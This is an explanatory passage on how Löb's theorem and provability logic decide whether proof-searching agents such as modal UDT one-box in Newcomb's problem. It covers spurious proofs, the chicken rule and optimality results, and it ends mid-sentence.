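# Löb's theorem and one-boxing by proof-searching agents in Newcomb's problem

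## Newcomb's problem as a program, and the logic needed to analyse it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-box", or action 1) or take both ("two-box", or action 2). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has made a forecast. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left the box empty. The player knows all of this. There are four conceivable payoffs:

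| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box (action 1) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box (action 2) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. Since the early 2010s, a small group of logicians and decision theorists has modelled the whole situation, including the player and the predictor, as a computer program in which both parties act on what they can prove about each other. This makes which players get the million a mathematical question, though it does not settle the disagreement about rationality. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, and on details of the programs that informal retellings tend to omit.

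### The quarrel over the boxes

The two-boxer argues from dominance. By the time the player chooses, the contents of the opaque box are fixed. If the box holds the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so a friend who could see into the opaque box would always recommend taking both. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, also recommends two-boxing, because the player's choice cannot change what is already in the box.

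One-boxers argue from the results. If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, and one-boxing stays ahead at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken them, therefore recommends one-boxing. Two-boxers answer that the predictor just offers better options to people who choose badly. That answer has some force if the predictor goes by personality or upbringing, but much less if it runs an exact copy of the player's decision procedure. The copy and the player cannot choose differently, so two of the four cells in the table describe impossible outcomes, including the $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the box is full.

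### U() and A()

Let the player be a program A() that returns 1 or 2, and let the situation be a program U() that returns the player's winnings in dollars:

```
def U():
    if predictor_fills_box():
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The story doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecast, but the program has to, in the function `predictor_fills_box()`. The simplest version is a simulating predictor, which runs the player's program, so the function is just the test `A() == 1`. Since A() takes no input and uses no randomness, both calls to it return the same number, and U() can return only $1,000,000 or $1,000. A proof predictor instead fills the box if and only if it finds a proof that A() returns 1, so a one-boxer gets $0 if no such proof exists.

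The player in the story knows the rules, so A() should have access to the text of U(). It needs to work out what U() returns if A() returns 1, and what U() returns if A() returns 2. It can't do this by running U(), because U() calls A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. Agents in this literature search for proofs about U() instead. The standard one, modal UDT ("updateless decision theory"), goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering.

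A proof about U() has to start from the text of U(), and that text includes the text of A(). So A() must somehow contain its own source code. Pasting it in does not work, since the pasted copy would need a pasted copy of its own. The way out is an old programmer's trick, the quine, a program that prints its own text. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the two-line program. The program is finite because its text occurs only twice, once as data and once as instructions, and the instructions rebuild the whole from the data. An agent can reconstruct its own source code in the same way and pass it to a proof search instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that, for any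 computation on a program's source code, some program carries out that computation on its own source code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" for both this trick and its counterpart in logic. The paper studies the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. It describes that game as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and its tools also apply there.

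A search through all possible proofs never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Barasz and colleagues avoid this limit by idealising the agent as a formula of arithmetic, which is true or false depending on whether certain proofs of any length exist. They admit that this is a bait-and-switch, but argue that the results also hold for actual programs with suitable limits, because there are versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

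### Peano arithmetic and the symbol □

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. A few axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors, and define addition and multiplication one step at a time. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula. Each states that if zero has the property expressed by the formula, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ.

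A theory of numbers can deal with programs and proofs because a number can encode any finite string of symbols. One method assigns a code number to each symbol, raises the first prime to the code of the first symbol, the second prime to the code of the second, and so on, then multiplies the results. Factorising the product recovers the string. Whether a given number encodes a correct proof of a given sentence can then be checked mechanically, and PA proves the right answer in every individual case. The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Similarly, "A() returns 1" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated A()=1.

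It is easy to slide between φ and □φ, and most mistakes in this area come from doing so. What PA can prove about □ comes down to three rules, the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces to Löb's own paper:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can verify. Condition 2 holds because a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ can be combined into a proof of ψ. Condition 3 is condition 1 formalised inside PA. The conditions do not include PA ⊢ □φ→φ, and the rest of the subject depends on this omission.

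Sentences need a way to refer to themselves, as programs do. In the lecture notes *Provability Logic*, Benjamin Church (2022) illustrates the method with a sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine. The sentence consists of the phrase "when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" written after its own quotation. It describes a string of words that is the sentence itself, without using the word "I".

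The diagonal lemma is the arithmetical version of the Python quine, with code numbers in place of quotation marks. For every property F that a formula of PA can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves "ψ holds if and only if the code number of ψ has property F". To build ψ, let d be the function that takes the code number of a formula with a gap x to the code number of the same formula with its own code number in the gap. Let n be the code number of the formula "d(x) has property F". Replacing x with n gives ψ, the sentence "d(n) has property F", and by the definition of d, d(n) is the code number of ψ.

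### Löb's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability to show that PA, if consistent, leaves some truths unproved. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Gödel's argument gets no grip on it. Such a sentence might be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither possibility looks contradictory. Martin Löb settled the matter with a theorem that covers far more than Henkin's sentence:

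> If PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ.

Henkin's sentence H satisfies H↔□H, so PA proves □H→H, so PA proves H. It is provable and true.

The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is that PA proves □φ→φ, meaning that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because although the implication is true for every φ, PA proves it only in the trivial case where it already proves φ.

The proof is short. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ→φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B equivalent to "if B is provable, then φ". Each of the following lines is then a theorem of PA:

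1. B ↔ (□B→φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(B → (□B→φ)), by condition 1 applied to half of line 1.
3. □B → (□□B→□φ), by condition 2, used twice on line 2.
4. □B → □□B, by condition 3.
5. □B → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → φ, from line 5 and the supposition □φ→φ.
7. B, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □B, by condition 1 applied to line 7.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6. B resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox. Replacing "provable" with "true" turns B into "if this sentence is true, then φ", from which one can apparently derive any φ. With provability there is no paradox, because PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, and the theorem applies only to those φ for which it does.

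PA can also carry out this whole argument about itself, which gives a formalised version of the theorem: PA ⊢ □(□φ→φ)→□φ.

When φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that if PA proves □⊥→⊥, then PA proves ⊥. "Not X" is logically equivalent to "if X, then a contradiction", so □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows: if PA proves its own consistency, then it proves a contradiction.

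In MIRI's *New report*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Patrick LaVictoire explains why Löb's theorem appears so often in the institute's papers. The theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, as happens with U() and A(). Suppose the player is the one-line program `return 2`. PA proves A()=2 immediately, but it cannot prove that there is no proof of A()=1. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that any sentence had no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. A proof predictor facing this player will leave the box empty, but PA cannot prove that it will. Barasz and colleagues make the same observation about a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they call the distinction essential.

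The remedy is to add the missing axiom, ¬□⊥, to PA. The resulting theory, PA+1, proves that the predictor will find no proof. By the same theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so the step can be repeated. Following Barasz and colleagues, let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes ¬□⊥, that is, when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is the sentence ¬□□⊥. In general, if □ⁿ⊥ denotes ⊥ with n boxes in front, the strongest axiom of PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⊥.

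### Why a self-referring agent has a definite action

Let p stand for A()=1. There are only two actions, so ¬p means A()=2. If the player decides by proof search, then PA proves, from the source code, an equivalence p↔F(p), where F is built from □ and the ordinary connectives. Two toy examples are the obliging player, which one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes (p↔□p), and the contrary player, which one-boxes if and only if PA does not prove that it one-boxes (p↔¬□p).

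An equation of the form p↔F(p) may not determine p. No sentence satisfies p↔¬p, and every sentence satisfies p↔p. But if every p in F(p) is inside a □, F(p) is called modalized in p, and the equation has a solution that is unique up to provable equivalence. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved this fixed point theorem independently in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, there is a formula H, not containing p, such that H↔F(H) is provable, and any other solution is provably equivalent to H.

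Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Suppose two sentences ψ and ψ′ both solve the equation. We reason inside PA. If ψ↔ψ′ is provable, then ψ and ψ′ are interchangeable within any □, by the derivability conditions. They occur in F only within a □, so F(ψ) and F(ψ′) are equivalent, and therefore so are ψ and ψ′. Thus PA proves □(ψ↔ψ′)→(ψ↔ψ′), and by Löb's theorem it also proves ψ↔ψ′. Existence takes longer to prove, but most published proofs include an algorithm for writing H down.

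Proof-searching players meet the condition by construction. The predictor may run A(), so a description of U() may well contain p outside any □. But the player never runs U() and only checks what is provable about it, so every p is inside a □ once the description of U() is substituted into the player's rule.

So the sentence A()=1 is provably equivalent to one particular H, however complicated the program is. Barasz and colleagues point out that what their own agents do to one another depends only on the agents' modal formulas. Similarly, two programmers who implement the same F in different languages get players that make the same choice. Whether H is true fully determines that choice, so we can find out what the player does by finding H and checking whether it is true.

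### Numbered worlds

Writing H down by hand is tedious and invites errors. There is a quicker method that only requires filling in a table. Picture a row of worlds with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world a sentence is either true or false. The contradiction ⊥ is false everywhere, the connectives work in the usual way at each world separately, and the box has one rule:

> □φ holds at world n exactly when φ holds at every lower-numbered world.

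World 0 has no worlds below it, so every sentence of the form □φ holds there, including □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at world 0, but □□⊥ holds. In general, □ⁿ⊥ holds at worlds 0 to n−1 and fails from world n on.

One can think of each world as a false hypothesis about which theory in the tower is the first inconsistent one. World 0 is the hypothesis that PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. World 1 is the hypothesis that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and World n is the hypothesis that PA+n is the first inconsistent theory. None of these worlds describes the actual numbers, since all the theories are consistent, but PA cannot rule out any of these hypotheses.

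For a sentence built only from ⊥, □ and connectives, the finished table answers three questions.

- PA proves the sentence if and only if it holds at all worlds.
- PA+n proves it if and only if it holds at world n and all higher worlds.
- The sentence is true if and only if it holds from some world on.

The criterion for PA rests on two theorems described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that provability logic, the modal logic of □ with Löb's theorem as its characteristic axiom, proves exactly the formulas that hold throughout certain finite trees of worlds. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this logic captures exactly what PA can prove about its own provability, as far as modal formulas can express it. For sentences without letters like p, only the number of steps one can still take from a position in a tree matters, so a row of numbers can replace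 the trees. The criterion for PA+n follows because PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥→φ, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds exactly at the worlds from n upward.

The criterion for truth requires that every sentence's truth value eventually stops changing as we move up the worlds. A boxed formula is true at world 0, and once it turns false it stays false, because the lower world where the formula inside the box is false is also below every later world. Each boxed part can therefore change its value only once, and if none of them changes in one step, nothing changes after that. So a sentence with k different boxed parts has settled by world k. If it is true from world n on, PA+n proves it, and what PA+n proves is true. If it is false from world n on, the same goes for its negation. The underlying fact is that each of these sentences is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, which Boolos (2010)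 describes in *On GL* as one of the oldest results in provability logic.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, explains how to fill in the column for p by computing F(p) at world 0, entering the result as the value of p there, and repeating this at each higher world in turn. The procedure isn't circular, because every p in F stands inside a □, so the value of F(p) at world n depends only on the values of p at lower worlds, which are already in the table. The column can therefore be filled in exactly one way, which illustrates the fixed point theorem.

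The obliging player's rule is p↔□p. At world 0, □p holds, so p holds. At world 1, p holds at every lower world, so □p holds, and so does p. The same argument works at every higher world, so PA proves that the obliging player one-boxes, just as it proves Henkin's sentence. In this setting, Löb's theorem is ordinary induction. If □φ→φ holds at every world, then φ holds at world 0 because □φ does, hence at world 1, and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, the program FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates with itself for the same reason.

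The same logic covers proof searches in stronger theories. The formula □_{PA+n}φ, which means "φ is provable in PA+n", is equivalent to □(¬□ⁿ⊥→φ). It therefore holds at world m exactly when φ holds at all the worlds from n to m−1, regardless of whether φ holds at worlds below n.

The contrary player, whose rule is p↔¬□p, makes a better exercise because its column is not constant. The columns for □⊥ and □□⊥ are there for comparison.

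| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □p | p (the same as ¬□p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

At world 0, □p holds, as every boxed sentence does, so p is false. At every higher world, □p fails because p is false at world 0, so p is true. Thus p and □⊥ have opposite truth values at every world, and H is ¬□⊥. This means the contrary player one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent.

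PA does not prove that this player one-boxes, since p fails at world 0, but PA+1 does, since p holds from world 1 on. The player does in fact one-box. Its payoff depends on the predictor. A simulating predictor runs the program, gets the output 1 and fills the box, so the player collects $1,000,000. A proof predictor that searches in PA finds no proof and leaves the box empty, so the player gets $0.

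## How modal UDT one-boxes when the predictor runs its program

The obliging and contrary players ignore money because their rules depend only on what is provable about their own choices. Modal UDT chooses by payoff, and it gets the million when the predictor simulates it. The argument for this is short once we have dealt with spurious proofs, which can lead a proof-searching agent to take five dollars when ten are on offer.

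Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to two ideas. First, an agent should choose a policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation, before it takes its observations into account. Second, it should treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, so that every copy of the algorithm makes the same choice. A player in Newcomb's problem observes nothing relevant before choosing, so a policy is just an action, and only the second idea matters here.

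### The algorithm and its formula

The same two researchers give the proof-searching version in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In the notation used so far, it looks like this:

```
def A():
    for outcome in outcomes:        # from best to worst
        for action in actions:      # in a fixed order
            if provable("A() == action implies U() == outcome"):
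                return action
    return default_action
```

The function `provable` requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. A program that searches for a proof of φ and stops when it finds one will stop exactly if φ is provable, so the oracle can determine whether any given φ is provable. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want a definition of the best choice, which doesn't need to run on a computer.

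The agent takes its default action when every search fails. The choice of default is arbitrary: Soares and Fallenstein use the first action on the list, while *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on turning such programs into formulas, uses the last. Some search always succeeds against a simulating predictor, so the agent never uses the default there, but the default will matter a great deal against a proof predictor.

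The tutorial's example shows how the translation works. A universe pays $10 for action 1 and $5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields $10, and otherwise ends up with action 2. Let p stand for A()=1 and u for U()=10. The text of U() gives u↔p, and the text of A() gives p↔□(p→u). Substituting the first into the second gives

p ↔ □(p→p).

The sentence p→p is a tautology, so PA proves it, and PA also proves that p→p is provable in PA. So PA proves p, and the agent takes action 1 and gets $10.

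With more outcomes, the formula gets longer but keeps the same form. The agent takes action 1 if some test for action 1 succeeds and no earlier test for action 2 does, or if all tests fail and action 1 is the default. As with the simpler players, the fixed point theorem then gives the agent a definite action. A computer can do the calculation, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that two of them had written.

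### Spurious proofs

In PA, "If the agent takes action 1, it gets $1,000,000" is a material conditional, which is false only if the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get $1,000,000. If PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, it therefore also proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets $1,001,000, that it gets nothing, and that it gets any other sum. These spurious proofs are valid, but they don't show how payoffs depend on actions.

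This problem is general. A deterministic program takes exactly one action, so every implication of the form "if the program takes action a, then X" is true when a is any other action. An agent that compares actions by what they imply is safe only if the theory it searches in can't prove which actions it will reject, or if proving this does no harm.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows how an agent can choose wrongly between an action that pays $5 and one that pays $10. The agent goes through possible payoffs for each action in some order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it tests $5 first for the $5 action and $0 first for the $10 action. It records $5 for the $5 action, because PA can prove that payoff from the text of the universe. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then PA also proves the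 spurious implication that if the agent takes the $10 action, it gets $0. The agent finds this proof first, so it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

Let q be the sentence "the agent takes the $5". The agent's behavior reduces to q↔□q, which is the obliging player's rule. By Löb's theorem, PA proves q, so the agent leaves the $10. The agent rejects the $10 because of the spurious proof, and this rejection makes the proof correct. If the agent had first tested a payoff of $10 for taking the $10, it would have recorded that payoff and taken the $10.

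*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from 2012, describes a similar failure in an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. Action 1 again pays $5 and anything else pays $10. The agent checks the proof it receives and acts on it only if it validly shows that some action is best. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets at most $5". The supplier looks for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. Suppose X is provable. Then the supplier finds a proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true, since the first half describes what happened and the second half has a false premise. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X→X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof of X, takes action 1, and gets $5 instead of $10.

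A supplier can also be badly behaved by accident. If the universe runs a long computation before it pays the $10, the proof that $10 is available gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that avoids the trap, based on an idea he shares with Vladimir Nesov. The universe is Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor. The agent searches for proofs in a formal theory S, which may be PA, and proceeds in three steps:

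1. If S proves of some action that the agent does not take it, take that action at once.
2. For each action, find a payoff that S proves to follow from it. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov. Slepnev calls it playing chicken with the universe. If S proves that the agent won't take one or more actions, the agent takes one of them. This never happens as long as S is sound, meaning that everything S proves is true, because the agent's action would make what S proved false.

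Two lemmas then show that the agent one-boxes. The first is that S proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000". Both implications follow from the text of U() alone, because the predictor and the payoff line call the same function.

The second lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved that one-boxing yields $42. S also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and U() can't return both, so S would prove that the agent does not one-box. That proof would trigger the chicken rule, which never happens if S is sound. The same argument applies to any other wrong payoff. So in step 2 the agent finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and in step 3 it one-boxes.

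Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, but corrected the post after a reader objected that it would only make S unsound. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves something false. Further discussion under the post showed that the consequences depend on which action S rules out. If S rules out the action that the chicken rule checks first, S can prove that it does so, conclude that the agent takes that action, and contradict itself. If S rules out only the action checked second, it can't conclude that the agent takes it without proving that it has not ruled out the first, which would require proving its own consistency. In that case the contradiction appears only in S plus the axiom that S is consistent.

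Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the rule because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, where the counterpart would be to take any action that has probability zero. These are fair criticisms of the rule as engineering, but they don't affect Slepnev's proof.

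### Why modal UDT needs no separate rule

Slepnev later recast the agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014). This version collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome and picks one with the best outcome, which amounts to searching from best to worst. It has no chicken rule. A reply in the discussion under the post explains that the 2011 agent needed one because it looks for only one payoff per action, so a spurious low payoff could keep it from finding the real one. Modal UDT doesn't stop at a low payoff while a better one is provable.

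Soares and Fallenstein give a version of the argument that covers any environment. Suppose PA proves that modal UDT does not take some action a. Then PA also proves, spuriously, that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The search therefore stops while testing the best outcome, and the agent takes either a or another action that provably leads to that outcome. Because PA is sound, the agent can't take a, so it takes the other action and gets the best outcome. If PA rules out no action, there are no spurious proofs of this kind.

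So spurious proofs may exist, but they can't lower the agent's payoff. In the tutorial's example, PA proves that the agent takes action 1. It therefore proves that action 2 is not taken, and that action 2 yields $10. The second proof is spurious but harmless, because the agent gets $10 anyway. The longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, claims that PA never rules out any action of the agent, but this example shows that the claim is a little too strong.

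Benson-Tilsen derives the same search order for agents that record the first provable payoff for each action. He asks which orders guarantee the best available payoff in every universe where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove what each action yields. Only testing the highest conceivable payoff first for every action gives this guarantee. If PA then rules out an action, the agent records the highest payoff for it, which gives the agent a reason to take it, so this order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

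The guarantee holds only when modal UDT evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider asking the algorithm to pick the best action for a program that always outputs "Low", in a universe that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the algorithm tests "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium". The earlier argument fails here because the recommendation doesn't affect what the program does, so a spurious proof no longer leads to a contradiction.

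### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

The following calculation applies modal UDT to the simulating predictor, using the numbered worlds. It is not a published result. As before, p stands for A()=1, and the agent tests one-boxing before two-boxing for each outcome. The outcomes are the four conceivable payoffs, listed from $1,001,000 down to $0. Since the predictor runs the agent's program, PA can prove from the text of U() that the payoff is $1,000,000 if p is true and $1,000 if p is false. The first three tests then simplify as follows.

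| Implication under test | Equivalent to | Action if PA proves it |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | ¬p | one-box |
| Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | p | two-box |
| One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | p→p | one-box |

The payoff of $1,001,000 can't occur, so "if I one-box, I get $1,001,000" is true only if the agent does not one-box. By the same reasoning, the second implication is equivalent to p. The third is a tautology, so the search never goes past it.

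The first two tests are the chicken rule, almost word for word. The agent one-boxes if PA proves that it doesn't one-box, and failing that, it two-boxes if PA proves that it doesn't two-box. Slepnev's 2011 agent, searching in PA and checking the actions in the same order, has exactly the same formula here:

p ↔ (□¬p ∨ ¬□p).

To fill in the table, recall that a boxed sentence holds at a world if the sentence inside holds at all lower-numbered worlds.

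| World | □¬p | □p | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | false | true | 2 |
| 2 | false | false | 1 |
| 3 | false | false | 1 |

At world 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the first test succeeds and the agent one-boxes. The only world below world 1 is world 0, where the agent one-boxes, so the first test fails and the second succeeds. The agent therefore two-boxes at world 1. From world 2 on, the lower worlds include one where the agent one-boxes and one where it two-boxes, so the first two tests fail. The third test succeeds, and the agent one-boxes.

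The sentence p is true if it holds at every world from some world on, and it does, so modal UDT one-boxes. The predictor runs the same program and gets the same answer, so the agent receives $1,000,000. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that the agent one-boxes, because p fails at world 1. PA+2 can, because p holds at world 2 and every world above it. In closed form, p is equivalent to □□⊥→□⊥, the statement that if PA+1 is inconsistent, then so is PA.

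World 1 also shows why the argument about spurious proofs needs more than consistency, although Soares and Fallenstein appeal only to consistency. At that world PA is consistent but proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent two-boxes in response, and no contradiction arises inside PA. Slepnev's readers had found this case when they asked what would follow if S ruled out only the action checked second. Readers had also asked which theory could show that the 2011 agent one-boxes, and one suggested something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If S is PA, the table shows that PA+2 is already strong enough.

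Both of the odd entries come from the search for $1,001,000. If the list of outcomes left out that impossible payoff, the agent would first try to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It would succeed at once and one-box at every world, so PA itself could prove that it one-boxes. The order of the actions also matters. An agent that tests two-boxing first has the row 2, 1, 1, 1, and so on, and PA+1 can prove that it one-boxes. These differences don't affect the payoff here, because a simulating predictor uses the agent's output, not a proof about it. The payoff is also the same if the predictor runs a disguised copy of the agent, so long as PA can prove that the two programs return the same number.

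This result doesn't need Löb's theorem. The numbered worlds rely on it, but the argument can be made without them. PA proves from the text of U() that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, by checking the two cases. The only earlier tests search for proofs that the agent doesn't one-box or doesn't two-box, and if either test succeeded, the agent's action would make a theorem of PA false. Since PA is sound, neither succeeds, and the agent one-boxes. PA never has to infer that a sentence is true from its provability, a step that becomes necessary only when the predictor itself relies on proofs.

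### How far the result extends

The argument used little about Newcomb's problem except that the agent affects the payoff only through its action. Benja Fallenstein generalized it to a theorem about problems that are provably extensional, meaning that PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is provably extensional when the predictor simulates the agent, but not when the predictor searches for proofs. The program `return 1` and the contrary player both one-box, but a predictor that searches in PA fills the box only for `return 1`.

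For provably extensional problems, modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA+n for a large enough n. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example that shows why it may need the extra axioms. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so action 1 is better, but PA can't prove that action 1 pays $10. Modal UDT therefore takes action 2 when it searches in PA. In PA+1, the consistency of PA is an axiom, so "action 1 yields $10" is provable and the agent takes action 1.

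The proof takes three steps. Let a be the best action in the problem, and consider the trivial program that always takes a. What that program gets is a definite fact, expressible with □, ⊥ and the connectives alone, and the truth value of any such sentence settles from some world on. So for large enough n, PA+n proves what the program gets. (If the description of the problem contains k different boxed parts, n = k will do. The universe just described has one, the statement that PA is inconsistent, and PA+1 was enough.)

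The problem is provably extensional, so PA proves that if modal UDT takes a, it gets whatever the trivial program gets. From this and the previous result, PA+n proves that if modal UDT takes a, it gets the best available outcome.

Finally, modal UDT searches outcomes from best to worst, so it either finds this implication or stops earlier at one with an outcome at least as good. PA+n is sound, so the implication the agent finds is true, and the agent gets that outcome by taking the action. No agent can do better, because every agent takes one of the available actions and gets the corresponding outcome.

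*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* extends the comparison to any rival agent that can be written as a modal formula. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if it searches in a sound theory that proves which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. A comment under the post credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with observing that a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices, so the axioms don't have to be tailored to the rival. According to another comment, the theorem should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

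The theorem must let n depend on the problem, because for any fixed agent one can construct a provably extensional problem on which that agent does badly. For example, let B be the action that modal UDT, using proofs in PA and testing action 1 first, takes in the following problem. Any agent gets $5 for taking action B and $10 for taking the other action. The fixed point theorem guarantees that B exists, even though B and the problem are defined in terms of each other. The payoff depends only on what the player does, so the problem is as fair as Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, but the targeted agent always gets $5.

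One can work out B from the table above. PA proves that the targeted agent gets $5 whatever it does, so the test "action 1 yields $10" again amounts to ¬p, and "action 2 yields $10" to p. The next test, "action 1 yields $5", succeeds at once. These are the same three tests as in Newcomb's problem, and the row is again 1, 2, 1, 1. So B is action 1, and the program `return 2` gets $10. PA+2 proves that B is action 1, so modal UDT with proofs in PA+2 takes action 2 and also gets $10, as the theorem guarantees. But one can then build a new problem that targets that agent, in which it gets $5.

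## How Löb's theorem proves that one-boxing pays against a proof-searching predictor

A simulating predictor copies the agent's output, so it makes no difference how the agent arrives at its choice. A proof predictor reads the agent's source code and looks for a proof about it:

```
def predictor_fills_box():
    return provable("A() == 1")
```

The rest of U() stays the same. Let p again stand for A()=1. The opaque box now holds the million exactly when □p is true, that is, when PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

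The only mistake this predictor can make is to leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes, as it does for the contrary player. It never fills the box for a two-boxer, because it fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and everything PA proves is true. No agent can therefore get $1,001,000. The most an agent can get is $1,000,000, and it gets that only if PA proves that it one-boxes.

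A predictor could also search for proofs of both one-boxing and two-boxing, in which case we have to specify what it does if it finds neither. The strict predictor above leaves the box empty, while a generous predictor would fill it unless it proved that the agent two-boxes. The difference matters whenever PA can't prove which choice the agent makes.

### An agent with a single search

The one-sided agent looks for a proof that one-boxing yields the million. If it finds one, it one-boxes, and otherwise it two-boxes:

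```
def A():
    if provable("A() == 1 implies U() == 1000000"):
        return 1
    else:
        return 2
```

The name reflects that the agent never tests what two-boxing yields. Slepnev studied the general form of this rule, "take the action if PA proves that the action implies the desired outcome", in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The rule guarantees that, in every universe, an agent that one-boxes gets $1,000,000, because it one-boxes only if PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and PA is sound.

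What the agent does against the strict predictor depends on a single equation. An agent that one-boxes gets whatever is in the opaque box, and the opaque box is full exactly when □p. The sentence that the agent tries to prove therefore amounts to p→□p, and its rule becomes

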